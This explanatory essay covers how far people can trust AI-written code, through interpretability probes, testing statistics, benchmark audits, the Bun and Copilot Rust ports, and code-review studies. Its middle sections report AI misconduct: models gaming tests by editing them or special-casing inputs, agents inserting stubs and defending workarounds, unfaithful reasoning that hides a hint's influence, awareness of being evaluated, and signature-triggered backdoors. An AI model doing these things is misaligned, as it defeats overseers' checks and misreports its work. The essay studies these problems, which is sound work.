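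Token probabilities might seem more useful than general knowledge of how the model works, because they describe a particular output. The model already computes a probability for each token, so an editor only has to choose a threshold and colour the tokens that fall below it.

Suppose that when the model writes the loop for the leftover cents, it gives the variable name "i" a probability of 0.5, "person" 0.3 and "k" 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the editor marks whichever name the model picks, although all three work equally well. The condition that prevents the loop from running on a refund might have a probability of 0.98, because almost every similar loop in the training text has it. The editor would then mark a harmless name and leave the defect unmarked, because a high probability means only that the code is usual, and here the usual code is wrong.

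Scoring whole lines adds a further distortion, because long lines can look doubtful even when no single token does. *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation* (Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2020) measured a line's uncertainty by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and subtracting the product from 1. A line of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, therefore has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. The researchers had TransCoder, the model whose red marks confused IBM's engineers, translate 400 programs, and compared these scores with the faults that an automatic code checker reported. They found practically no correlation (0.11 at most). The checker looks for problems such as undefined variables and unconventional names, so the comparison does not cover code that runs cleanly but gives the wrong result.

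Helena Vasconcelos, who led the maze experiments, also led a test of highlights in code, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers each corrected flawed solutions to three programming tasks, with ten minutes for each task. The solutions came from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. One solution had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694. The third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had other programmers fix the same code beforehand and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. They set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

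| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests the corrected code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens that participants changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Participants worked reliably faster with predicted edits than with low-probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Low-probability highlights were no better than no highlights on any measure.

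One of the three tasks was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's function added a stray zero to every result. The low-probability highlights fell on ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return". The only predicted edit was to the zero. Deleting it made the function pass all the tests participants had, though it still failed on one unusual input.

The better highlights contained no information about the model. They summarised what six people had done after checking the same code, so they would not be available for a function a model had just written. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company with records of millions of edits could train a general predictor that learns from people's corrections where generated code tends to be wrong.

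### Predicting correctness from hidden states

A model's final probabilities leave out most of what it computed to produce them. Several recent studies examine the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers train a simple program called a probe to predict a property of the text from these numbers, in this case whether code is correct.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied four open models with seven or eight billion weights. They fed each model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. In their most successful method, they averaged the hidden states for the correct programs, did the same for the incorrect ones, and subtracted:

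v = average(correct) − average(incorrect)

The result v is a direction in the space of hidden states. To score a new program with hidden state h, they measured how far h points that way:

score = (h · v) / |v|

They then tested how often the highest-scoring of four candidate programs was the correct one, which guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use common software libraries, the best setup picked the correct program 71 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model, when the direction was fitted on other tasks in the same set. When the direction was fitted on a different benchmark, the same setup picked correctly only 36 to 41 percent of the time for three of the models. When it was fitted on tasks that a language model had invented, the rate was 16 to 28 percent across all four models, about what guessing would give.

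The signal sometimes persisted. On HumanEval, which has 164 simpler problems, a different setup fitted on the outside benchmark picked the correct program 55 to 79 percent of the time for three models. But the generality problem remained, because no setup was best on both sets of tasks. A user would have to know which kind of task she had before she could choose a probe.

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that their directions were picking up incidental differences, such as variable names or programming style, so they built pairs of programs that differed only by a small planted bug, such as a minus in place of a plus. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on these pairs accurately separated correct from buggy programs in other such pairs, but they were no better at ranking programs written by models.

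Part of the signal exists before the model writes any code. Di Cicco's *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict success from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, even after controlling for the prompt's length. Such a probe could warn users that a request is likely to go wrong. But it can't distinguish between two answers to the same request, so it is more like a track record tailored to that request than a check on the function.

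Other researchers are extending the approach. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) investigates whether probes can identify the faulty line in addition to judging the whole answer. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies probes to agents that rewrite real programs over many steps.

*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, November 2026) combines internal features with output statistics. Its method compares a small model's tokens with reference answers, usually from a much larger model, and learns which internal features go with agreement. When the small model answers a new question, the method uses those features to estimate how typical each token is of an answer that matches the reference. It combines these estimates with ordinary statistics, such as how probable the tokens were and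 how widely the model spread its probabilities, into 15 indicators. A classifier then uses the indicators to predict whether the answer is right.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the classifier correctly identifies, so guessing scores 0.5. For very short programs in a toy language with eight symbols, a simple classifier scored 0.78 and the best neural network 0.83, while the best single conventional confidence measure scored 0.71. For maths problems, the simple classifier did no better than the best single conventional measure, scoring 0.65 or 0.71 depending on how the researchers judged the solutions. When they trained it on one batch of maths problems and tested it on the next, its score fell to about 0.5. They attribute the drop to differences between the batches, but an engineer's next request may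 also differ from earlier ones.

Even a steady 0.8 would leave a lot of checking to do. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 short functions right, and a detector correctly classifies 80 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. The detector flags four of the five wrong functions, along with 19 of the right ones, and misses one defect. If an engineer has time to review only 23 functions, the flagged ones are a good choice, but she could not safely merge the other 77 unread if even one bad refund is unacceptable. Anyone can also find out whether a program in the toy language is correct by running it, which is how the researchers labelled their data.

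*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that a probe may score well partly because it has learned the task itself, and that the model may be unable to use an answer that a probe can read from its hidden states. The second caution matters mainly to scientists who want to explain the model, since a probe's warning can be useful whatever the model does with the information. A more practical obstacle for engineers is that probes need hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide.

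### When a model describes its own method

The model can also describe its reasoning in words, which takes no special access. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced which internal features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations. One estimated the rough size of the sum. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

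Nothing suggests that the false explanation was an attempt to deceive. The model learned to write explanations from text by people, who do carry the 1, but during training it learned to add in a different way. The false explanation does not affect the sum, which anyone can check.

In another example from the same work, a user asked Claude for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude's written working gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. The researchers found that Claude had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, which the written working did not disclose. Knowing this would be a good reason to distrust the result, but a calculator is enough to reject it, because the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is therefore 3.

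Other researchers at Anthropic measured how often such omissions happen. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so users can't take detail as a sign that an account is faithful. Developers have since replaced both models, and the figures may not hold for their successors. The experiment covers only influences that the researchers planted, because they had no way of knowing what else had affected the answers.

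Models' ratings of their own answers are also unreliable. Earlier studies found that these ratings correlate with correctness, but Ermilova and colleagues found no correlation on medical questions.

Written reasoning is still worth reading, since it may mention an assumption that the code leaves implicit. If it includes the assumption that all sums would be positive, the engineer has found her defect, whether or not this describes the model's actual computation. A statement that refunds were considered doesn't show that the code handles them, so she would still need to test one.

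### Tendencies that testing cannot reveal

So far, checking a model's output has been at least as useful as understanding how the model works, and usually more useful. The strongest reason to examine the model itself is that it may behave in ways that tests never reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide such behaviour in a classifier.

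The construction uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer takes an ordinary model and adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever output the trainer wants. The trainer can change small details of an input, such as a loan application, so that it contains a valid signature.

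The proof works by contradiction. If a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs found an input on which the altered model differs from the original, that input would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Therefore, if forging signatures is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is too. If an input has room for a 256-bit signature and only one value is valid, a random guess succeeds about once in 10^77 attempts.

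The result assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers widely accept, and that the tester has limited computing power. It also requires inputs long enough to hold a signature and someone who deliberately tampers with the model. It is not evidence that any model on the market contains a backdoor, or that one could arise by accident. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the black-box construction does not depend on the output being a label, so the same component could be attached to a model that writes code.

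The altered model would get the same benchmark scores as the unaltered one, so no amount of ordinary testing could rule out a backdoor. A buyer who relies on a model's record must therefore also trust whoever trained it.

If a trigger in the engineer's request caused the model to write a faulty function, however, the fault would be in the code, where she could find it like any other. If she only tests the code, the theorem applies to it too, because code can also contain a signature check. But a reader would notice unexplained cryptography in an eight-line function for splitting a bill, and a proof covering every possible input would rule it out. The check might go undetected in a change of several thousand lines that nobody reads.

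Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about ordinary use, even if the model's trainers are honest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most recent models. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. Testers therefore have few observations of how it behaves when it does not consider this possibility, though the result does not establish that it would behave worse.

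The bill-splitting function returns the same three refunds of 33 cents to customers as it does in a test. Code could be written to detect a testing environment, but a reviewer could read the lines that did so. Checking a finished output therefore avoids the problem of a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. An agent that reads files and sends messages as it goes acts before there is a finished output to check, so people who let one run unattended have to depend much more on its record.

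### What interpretability can deliver

Researchers have had some success in finding hidden tendencies by examining a model directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an aim that it would not disclose, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. They also knew that there was something to find.

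Work from late 2026 supports both optimism and caution. The progress with single neurons that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues report is encouraging, as is the tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, though its descriptions of internal states need checking like any other explanation. The shift in Anthropic's priorities that Lindsey reports is a reason for caution, as are the results from the correctness probes of Ribeiro and colleagues, which detect a real signal in one set of tasks but can fail to detect it in the next.

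There may also be limits that better tools can't remove. Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a simple kind of network whose trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They proved that even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell this network from an honestly trained one, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has extended that proof to networks like those behind Claude or GPT, so we don't know from it how much inspecting them could reveal.

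For now, interpretability can help a model's makers decide what to test and sometimes expose a tendency that prompting missed. It cannot rule out such tendencies or prove that a function the model wrote handles refunds. The engineer can't inspect a hosted model this way because she has neither its weights nor its training data, so she depends on the company that trained it to do so and publish what it finds.

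## How far tests can vouch for generated code

An engineer who uses a hosted model can't inspect its weights, but she can run the function it wrote as often as she likes. A passing test suite shows that the function gives the expected result for each input in the suite, under the conditions of that run. How much she can conclude about other inputs depends on how she chose the ones she tested.

### What a run without failures establishes

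Statistics gives a precise answer in one case. Suppose the engineer picks requests at random from the app's real use and knows the right answer to each. Let p be the share of real requests that the function gets wrong. If each pick is independent of the others, the chance that n tests all pass is:

(1 − p)^n

A high failure rate makes a long clean run improbable. To find the rate at which its chance drops to 5 percent, she sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

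p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a large number of tests, n, all pass, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the code's failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

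A function with a low failure rate can still have a serious defect. Suppose one request in 500 is a refund that doesn't divide evenly, and the function gets these refunds wrong. Three hundred random tests have a 55 percent chance of including no such refund, since 0.998^300 is about 0.55. The engineer would then correctly conclude that the function fails on fewer than 1 percent of requests. But if the app handles 10,000 requests a day, it will still miscalculate about 20 refunds a day.

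Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to software that must almost never fail. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets like those for flight controls, around one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

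Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Other evidence, such as a record of similar systems or a proof about the code, can justify more confidence, but they doubted that it could support a numerical reliability estimate high enough for the most critical software.

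An ordinary test suite doesn't support even the modest claims in the table. Programmers usually invent the test inputs, so a clean run gives no estimate of how often the code fails in use. Fifty tests that all split positive sums provide evidence closer to that of one test than of fifty. The expected answers may also be wrong. And programmers revise the code until the tests pass. Each revision makes a new program, so strictly the count of passed tests restarts at zero. Rerunning the old inputs is weak evidence because the programmer revised the code to pass them.

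Invented tests can still be much better than random ones at finding defects. The engineer could use property-based testing, in which software generates many inputs and checks a general rule, here that the shares add up to the sum. If the software picks sums between minus 10,000 and 10,000 whole cents and between one and ten people, about 35 percent of the inputs expose the refund defect, and the chance that 20 inputs all miss it is about 1 in 6,000. She would almost certainly find the bug, but she wouldn't learn how often customers get wrong refunds. She would also have to remember that refunds exist so that she allows negative sums.

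### When the same model writes the code and the tests

If the engineer also asks the model to write the tests, the tests may omit refunds, as the code did. The model may also run the function, get three refunds of 33 cents for a refund of 100, and record that as the expected result. The test would then fail when someone repaired the function.

Suppose a model writes 100 functions, of which 20 are wrong, and that no test rejects a right one. If an independent tester's suites expose 80 percent of the wrong functions, four get through. The tests accept 84 functions, and 95 percent of those are right. Now suppose the model writes the suites itself, and that half of the wrong functions come from a misunderstanding that it repeats in the tests. Those ten all pass. The tests expose 80 percent of the other ten, so 12 wrong functions get through altogether. The tests now accept 92 functions, of which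 87 percent are right. If c is the share of defects that come from a shared misunderstanding and d is the share of the others that the tests expose, the share that gets through is:

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

Writing more tests of the same kind can raise d to 1, but the share that gets through never falls below c, which is half in this example.

Errors can coincide even when programmers work separately. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program, then ran every version on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, apparently because some cases were hard for everyone. Language models also share much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found, on one leaderboard, that when two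 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Having a second model write the tests probably helps, but it doesn't make the tests independent of the code.

Mathews and Nagappan found in 2024 that several test-writing tools are designed to discard generated tests that fail on the current code. This removes faulty tests, but it also removes the tests that would have exposed a bug in the code.

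Agents that write, test and submit their own work combine these weaknesses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them, so its decision to submit was worthless as a sign of success. The most useful tests come from somebody with different information, such as the person who wrote the refund policy, or from an older program that people already rely on.

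### Weak tests in benchmarks

Researchers can measure how much passing a benchmark's tests overstates correctness by writing stronger tests and running the same code again. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with EvalPlus. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, had fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and they increased that number 80-fold. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent. They also found errors in some of the benchmark's human-written reference solutions. The models they tested are long out of date, but later audits of larger tasks found the same weakness in the tests.

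Those audits concern SWE-bench, which takes real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code, and the benchmark accepts the change if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix, along with some older ones. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined accepted changes by three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix touched. When they ran each project's full test suite, 7.8 percent of the accepted changes failed. They then generated new tests to compare each change with the original fix, and almost 30 percent of the accepted changes behaved differently.

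Two fixes can differ and both be acceptable. The researchers inspected the differing changes by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong. They estimated that weak tests had inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for wrong solutions more aggressively by creating plausible but faulty changes and adding tests until those changes failed. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the leading agents' changes that the benchmark had accepted, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent had tests that rejected working solutions, for example by requiring a function name missing from the task description. Weak tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so these errors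 can partly cancel out in an average even when the tests misjudge many individual changes.

A project may not want a change even if it works correctly. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reports a study in which the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which changes were written by AI, and approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones. METR scaled the AI results to allow for such strict or inconsistent reviewing, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage elsewhere in the program and sometimes failure to solve the problem at all.

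The agents in METR's comparison dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, so some of the rejected work may have been fixable. Still, a team that merged everything that passed the tests would have accepted about twice as much as these maintainers wanted.

### Models that learn to pass tests

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, software runs the tests, and training makes programs that pass more probable. The tests stand in for what the user wants. If the only test of a bill-splitting function divides 100 among three people and expects 34, 33 and 33, a correct function passes, but so does a program that just returns those numbers for that input. Both programs earn the same reward.

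*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) measures how often models take such shortcuts. It alters the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written description, for instance by changing an expected result by one. No program can then both follow the description and pass, so every pass violates the description. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, but only about 3 percent of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised particular inputs or redefined what it means for two values to be equal.

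The 76 percent figure comes from a situation built to tempt a model, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary solutions are fraudulent. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-5. Still, keeping some tests out of the model's reach is a useful precaution, because the shortcuts almost disappeared when the researchers hid the tests. Agents have sometimes also interfered with the systems that graded them, so the software that runs the tests needs protection too.

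When a team generates many versions and keeps the one with the best test score, it favours anything that raises the score. That includes faults the score doesn't register, such as the broken data rules in the flight-delay experiment.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes had caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the team decided that the result was good enough. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not disinterested.

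Bun's large test suite was written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing an actual result with an expected one. Because the tests came from the old program, they couldn't contain a misunderstanding that arose in the translation. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. A separate copy isn't committed to the first one's reasoning, but it has the same training, so this arrangement reduces correlated error without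 removing it.

When Sumner told the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do nothing useful. They also began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

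The full test suite passed on six platforms on May 14, 11 days after the work began. Jarmak separates the question of whether a check ran properly on the intended version from whether it can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Sumner addressed the first question by confirming by hand that the tests were running. Sumner also tried a number of commands, and merged a change of more than a million added lines. Sumner had read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but doesn't claim that anyone read all of it. The passing suite gave Sumner enough confidence to commit to the new version but not yet to release it.

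By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions, things that used to work and had stopped working, and had fixed them all. The suite had passed without detecting them. The 3/n rule can't be used on the assertions to estimate how many defects remained, because the assertions were not random samples of what users do and the agents had spent days revising the code until the assertions passed. Applying the rule anyway would give a misleading failure rate of below about two in a million.

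Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, much like the C function that Trail of Bits had models translate into Python. In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a line that checks an assumption. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust ran its equivalent only in the developers' debugging version. In the version that users received, the file was never added to the list, and in some projects this broke a feature for updating web pages during development. In another case, a temporary value left over from the translation lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only very large projects reached that limit, and Bun crashed on them.

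After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many generated inputs to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people reviewed. Sumner also lists 128 bugs from the last Zig release that the new version no longer has.

Using the generated code in a released product supplied another kind of evidence. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The developer Simon Willison found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the tool, which supports the claim that the Rust version was in wide use. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was less impressed. By July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release,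 and the open pull requests from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Those requests are not a count of defects, but somebody had to deal with them, and Lockwood is right that Sumner's figures of 11 days and $165,000 for the port leave out the time and money needed to make it fit to release.

### Rebuilding GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub migrated its Copilot runtime more gradually. The runtime is the software that runs the coding agent's sessions and tools and sends requests to the models. Over about 14.5 weeks, Stephen Toub and a set of agents moved it from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production code. Toub did most of the work while the rest of the team kept adding features, according to a passage quoted by Downie (2026) in *Making the migration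 affordable*.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so users were running each new part while the agents were still translating others. If something broke, the team had a short list of recent changes to examine, whereas Bun's developers had a million new lines.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing and human review among the methods and counts 128 pull requests. Each pull request averaged more than 6,000 lines of finished code, far more than a person can read closely in one sitting. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. As with Bun, the team accepted the code on the basis of tests, partial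 reading and experience in use. Engineer's Codex reports large improvements in startup time and memory use but no count of later defects, so the case is better evidence that a team can ship code this way than of how often such code fails.

Both projects had an old program that served as a specification, which most generated code lacks. Wherever a test was missing, an engineer could run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Engineer's Codex considers rewrites especially suitable for agents for this reason, and considers new software harder because often nobody has yet decided what it should do. But it warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour even in a rewrite.

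### Security, maintainability and unstated requirements

Most tests confirm that a program does something it should, so they can miss security flaws, which let an attacker make the program do something it must never do. Suppose the expense app has a page that lists a group's bills. A test logs in as a member, requests the page and checks that the list is right. The test would pass even if the app never checked membership and showed the same list to a stranger who guessed the group's number.

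*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) measured the gap between working and secure code using 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 61 percent of them, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were secure. The researchers had picked requests for which human programmers had once written vulnerable code, so typical tasks would give a smaller gap. Trail of Bits recommends that models build login systems and similar features from components that specialists have already verified. This leaves a team with less new code that could contain flaws its tests miss.

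Maintainability is harder to test because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. A function can pass every test and still duplicate code from elsewhere in the project or put the refund rule where the next engineer won't look. Sumner had the agents keep the structure of the Zig code so that anyone who understood the old version could follow the new one. The tests would also have passed with a structure the team found unreadable. METR's maintainers rejected some working changes for reasons like these.

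Some requirements go untested because nobody thought to state them. When Downie moved the blogging program DasBlog to a newer platform, years before these tools existed, old web addresses and users' existing passwords still had to work. Someone who asks an agent to "port the blog" may mention neither. The request for the bill-splitting function also left out fairness. If the same three friends split 300 bills that each leave one cent over, the first person on the list will have paid three dollars more than each of the others.

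## What human review of generated code catches and costs

A reviewer who pictures the same friends using the bill-splitting function every week might notice that it is unfair, even though nobody wrote a requirement or a test for fairness. But reviewers miss things, and their time is expensive.

### How a reviewer examines a generated change

A reviewer first has to work out what the change is meant to do. A human author can explain this, but for generated code the closest substitute is often the prompt. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners, 14 used the prompt displayed above the code. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check that the code met it. Seven treated it as documentation of what the code did, and two did both. Treating the prompt as documentation is riskier because the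 code may not do what the prompt asked. The engineer's prompt would be incomplete even as a requirement because it doesn't mention refunds, so her reviewer would have to get the refund rule from somebody who knows the business.

The reviewer then traces the cases most likely to go wrong. A refund of 100 cents comes out a cent short. An empty list of people makes the function divide by zero and stop with an error. Running the code can confirm both results. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), participants ran their programs to look at the output about 7.5 times per task. They used a debugger, which pauses a program so that a person can inspect it, about 2.4 times per task.

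The reviewer also reads the tests to see which cases they leave out and where the expected answers came from. For complicated logic, some reviewers rewrite part of the code themselves and compare the results. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed were more likely to do this when an AI had written the change.

These steps require an understanding of Java, the app and its refund rule, but not of language models. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study did complain that a human coder can explain their ideas, whereas nobody knew how Copilot had generated its code. That participant needed a statement of the code's purpose, which a description of how Copilot computes probabilities would not have supplied.

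### How many defects reviewers find

Tang and colleagues gave 28 people at a university, most of them students, three small Java programs with 12 bugs in code that Copilot had written. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. The 14 who knew Copilot had written it fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6 percent for the 14 who did not know. Eleven of the uninformed participants never realised an AI had written the code.

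The gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Even the informed group left more than 40 percent of the bugs unfixed, although their whole task was to look for them. Experienced engineers would probably do better, and some participants may have found bugs they could not fix in time.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit from knowing the code's origin. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and it did not clearly alter the effect of complexity.

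The difference between the tasks may explain why the results disagree. Every program in Tang and colleagues' study contained bugs, so extra suspicion could only help. Singh and colleagues also included correct revisions, which a suspicious reviewer might wrongly reject. Singh and colleagues' experiment is larger and closer to a reviewer's decision about a pull request, so it is the better guide to the effect of a label alone. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but that label referred to an automatic repair tool from before language models.

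Khojah and colleagues measured how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way people read it. Their 32 participants came from 20 organisations and had seven years of experience on average. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool called CodeForgeAI. They varied which passages carried the label, so some participants saw a passage with it and others saw the same passage without it.

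Participants spent longer looking at code they believed an AI had written. For a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, the label added about five seconds. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. Many participants said they had also read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data did not support this. Eye movements are shorter when people read line by line than when they skim, and the label did not change their length.

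The extra time may still have helped, since earlier research found that people who look longer at buggy code tend to find more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped people find more faults.

The label also changed what 12 of the participants looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to focus on style and consistency because they expected the logic to be right, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. With the bill-splitting function, the first group would have been more likely to miss the refund defect. General beliefs about how AI fails can therefore lead reviewers to look in the wrong place as well as the right one.

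### When a review is worth its cost

A team can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Let p be the probability that a change contains a defect, d the share of such defects that a review catches, L the average loss if a defect gets through, and C the cost of the review. Merging the change unread leads to an average loss of p × L. Reviewing it first reduces that loss to p × (1 − d) × L but adds C. Review therefore pays for itself when:

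p × d × L > C

Individual users seem to weigh effort against benefit in a similar way, as the maze experiments suggested.

In the earlier example with independent tests, four of the 84 functions that passed were wrong, so p is about 0.05. Suppose a review catches 60 percent of such defects, an uncaught defect costs the company $2,000 in corrections and customer support, and a reviewer who costs $90 an hour needs ten minutes per function. The expected benefit of reviewing a function is 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $60, and the review costs $15. The review would break even if it caught only 15 percent of the defects.

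The next column of the table applies the rule to a large change that affects several files. The last column shows what happens if the engineer splits that change into ten parts and submits them separately. All the figures are invented.

| Quantity | Short function | Large change | One of ten parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a defect (p) | 5% | 35% | 4.2% |
| Share of defects caught (d) | 60% | 25% | 60% |
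| Loss per defect (L) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
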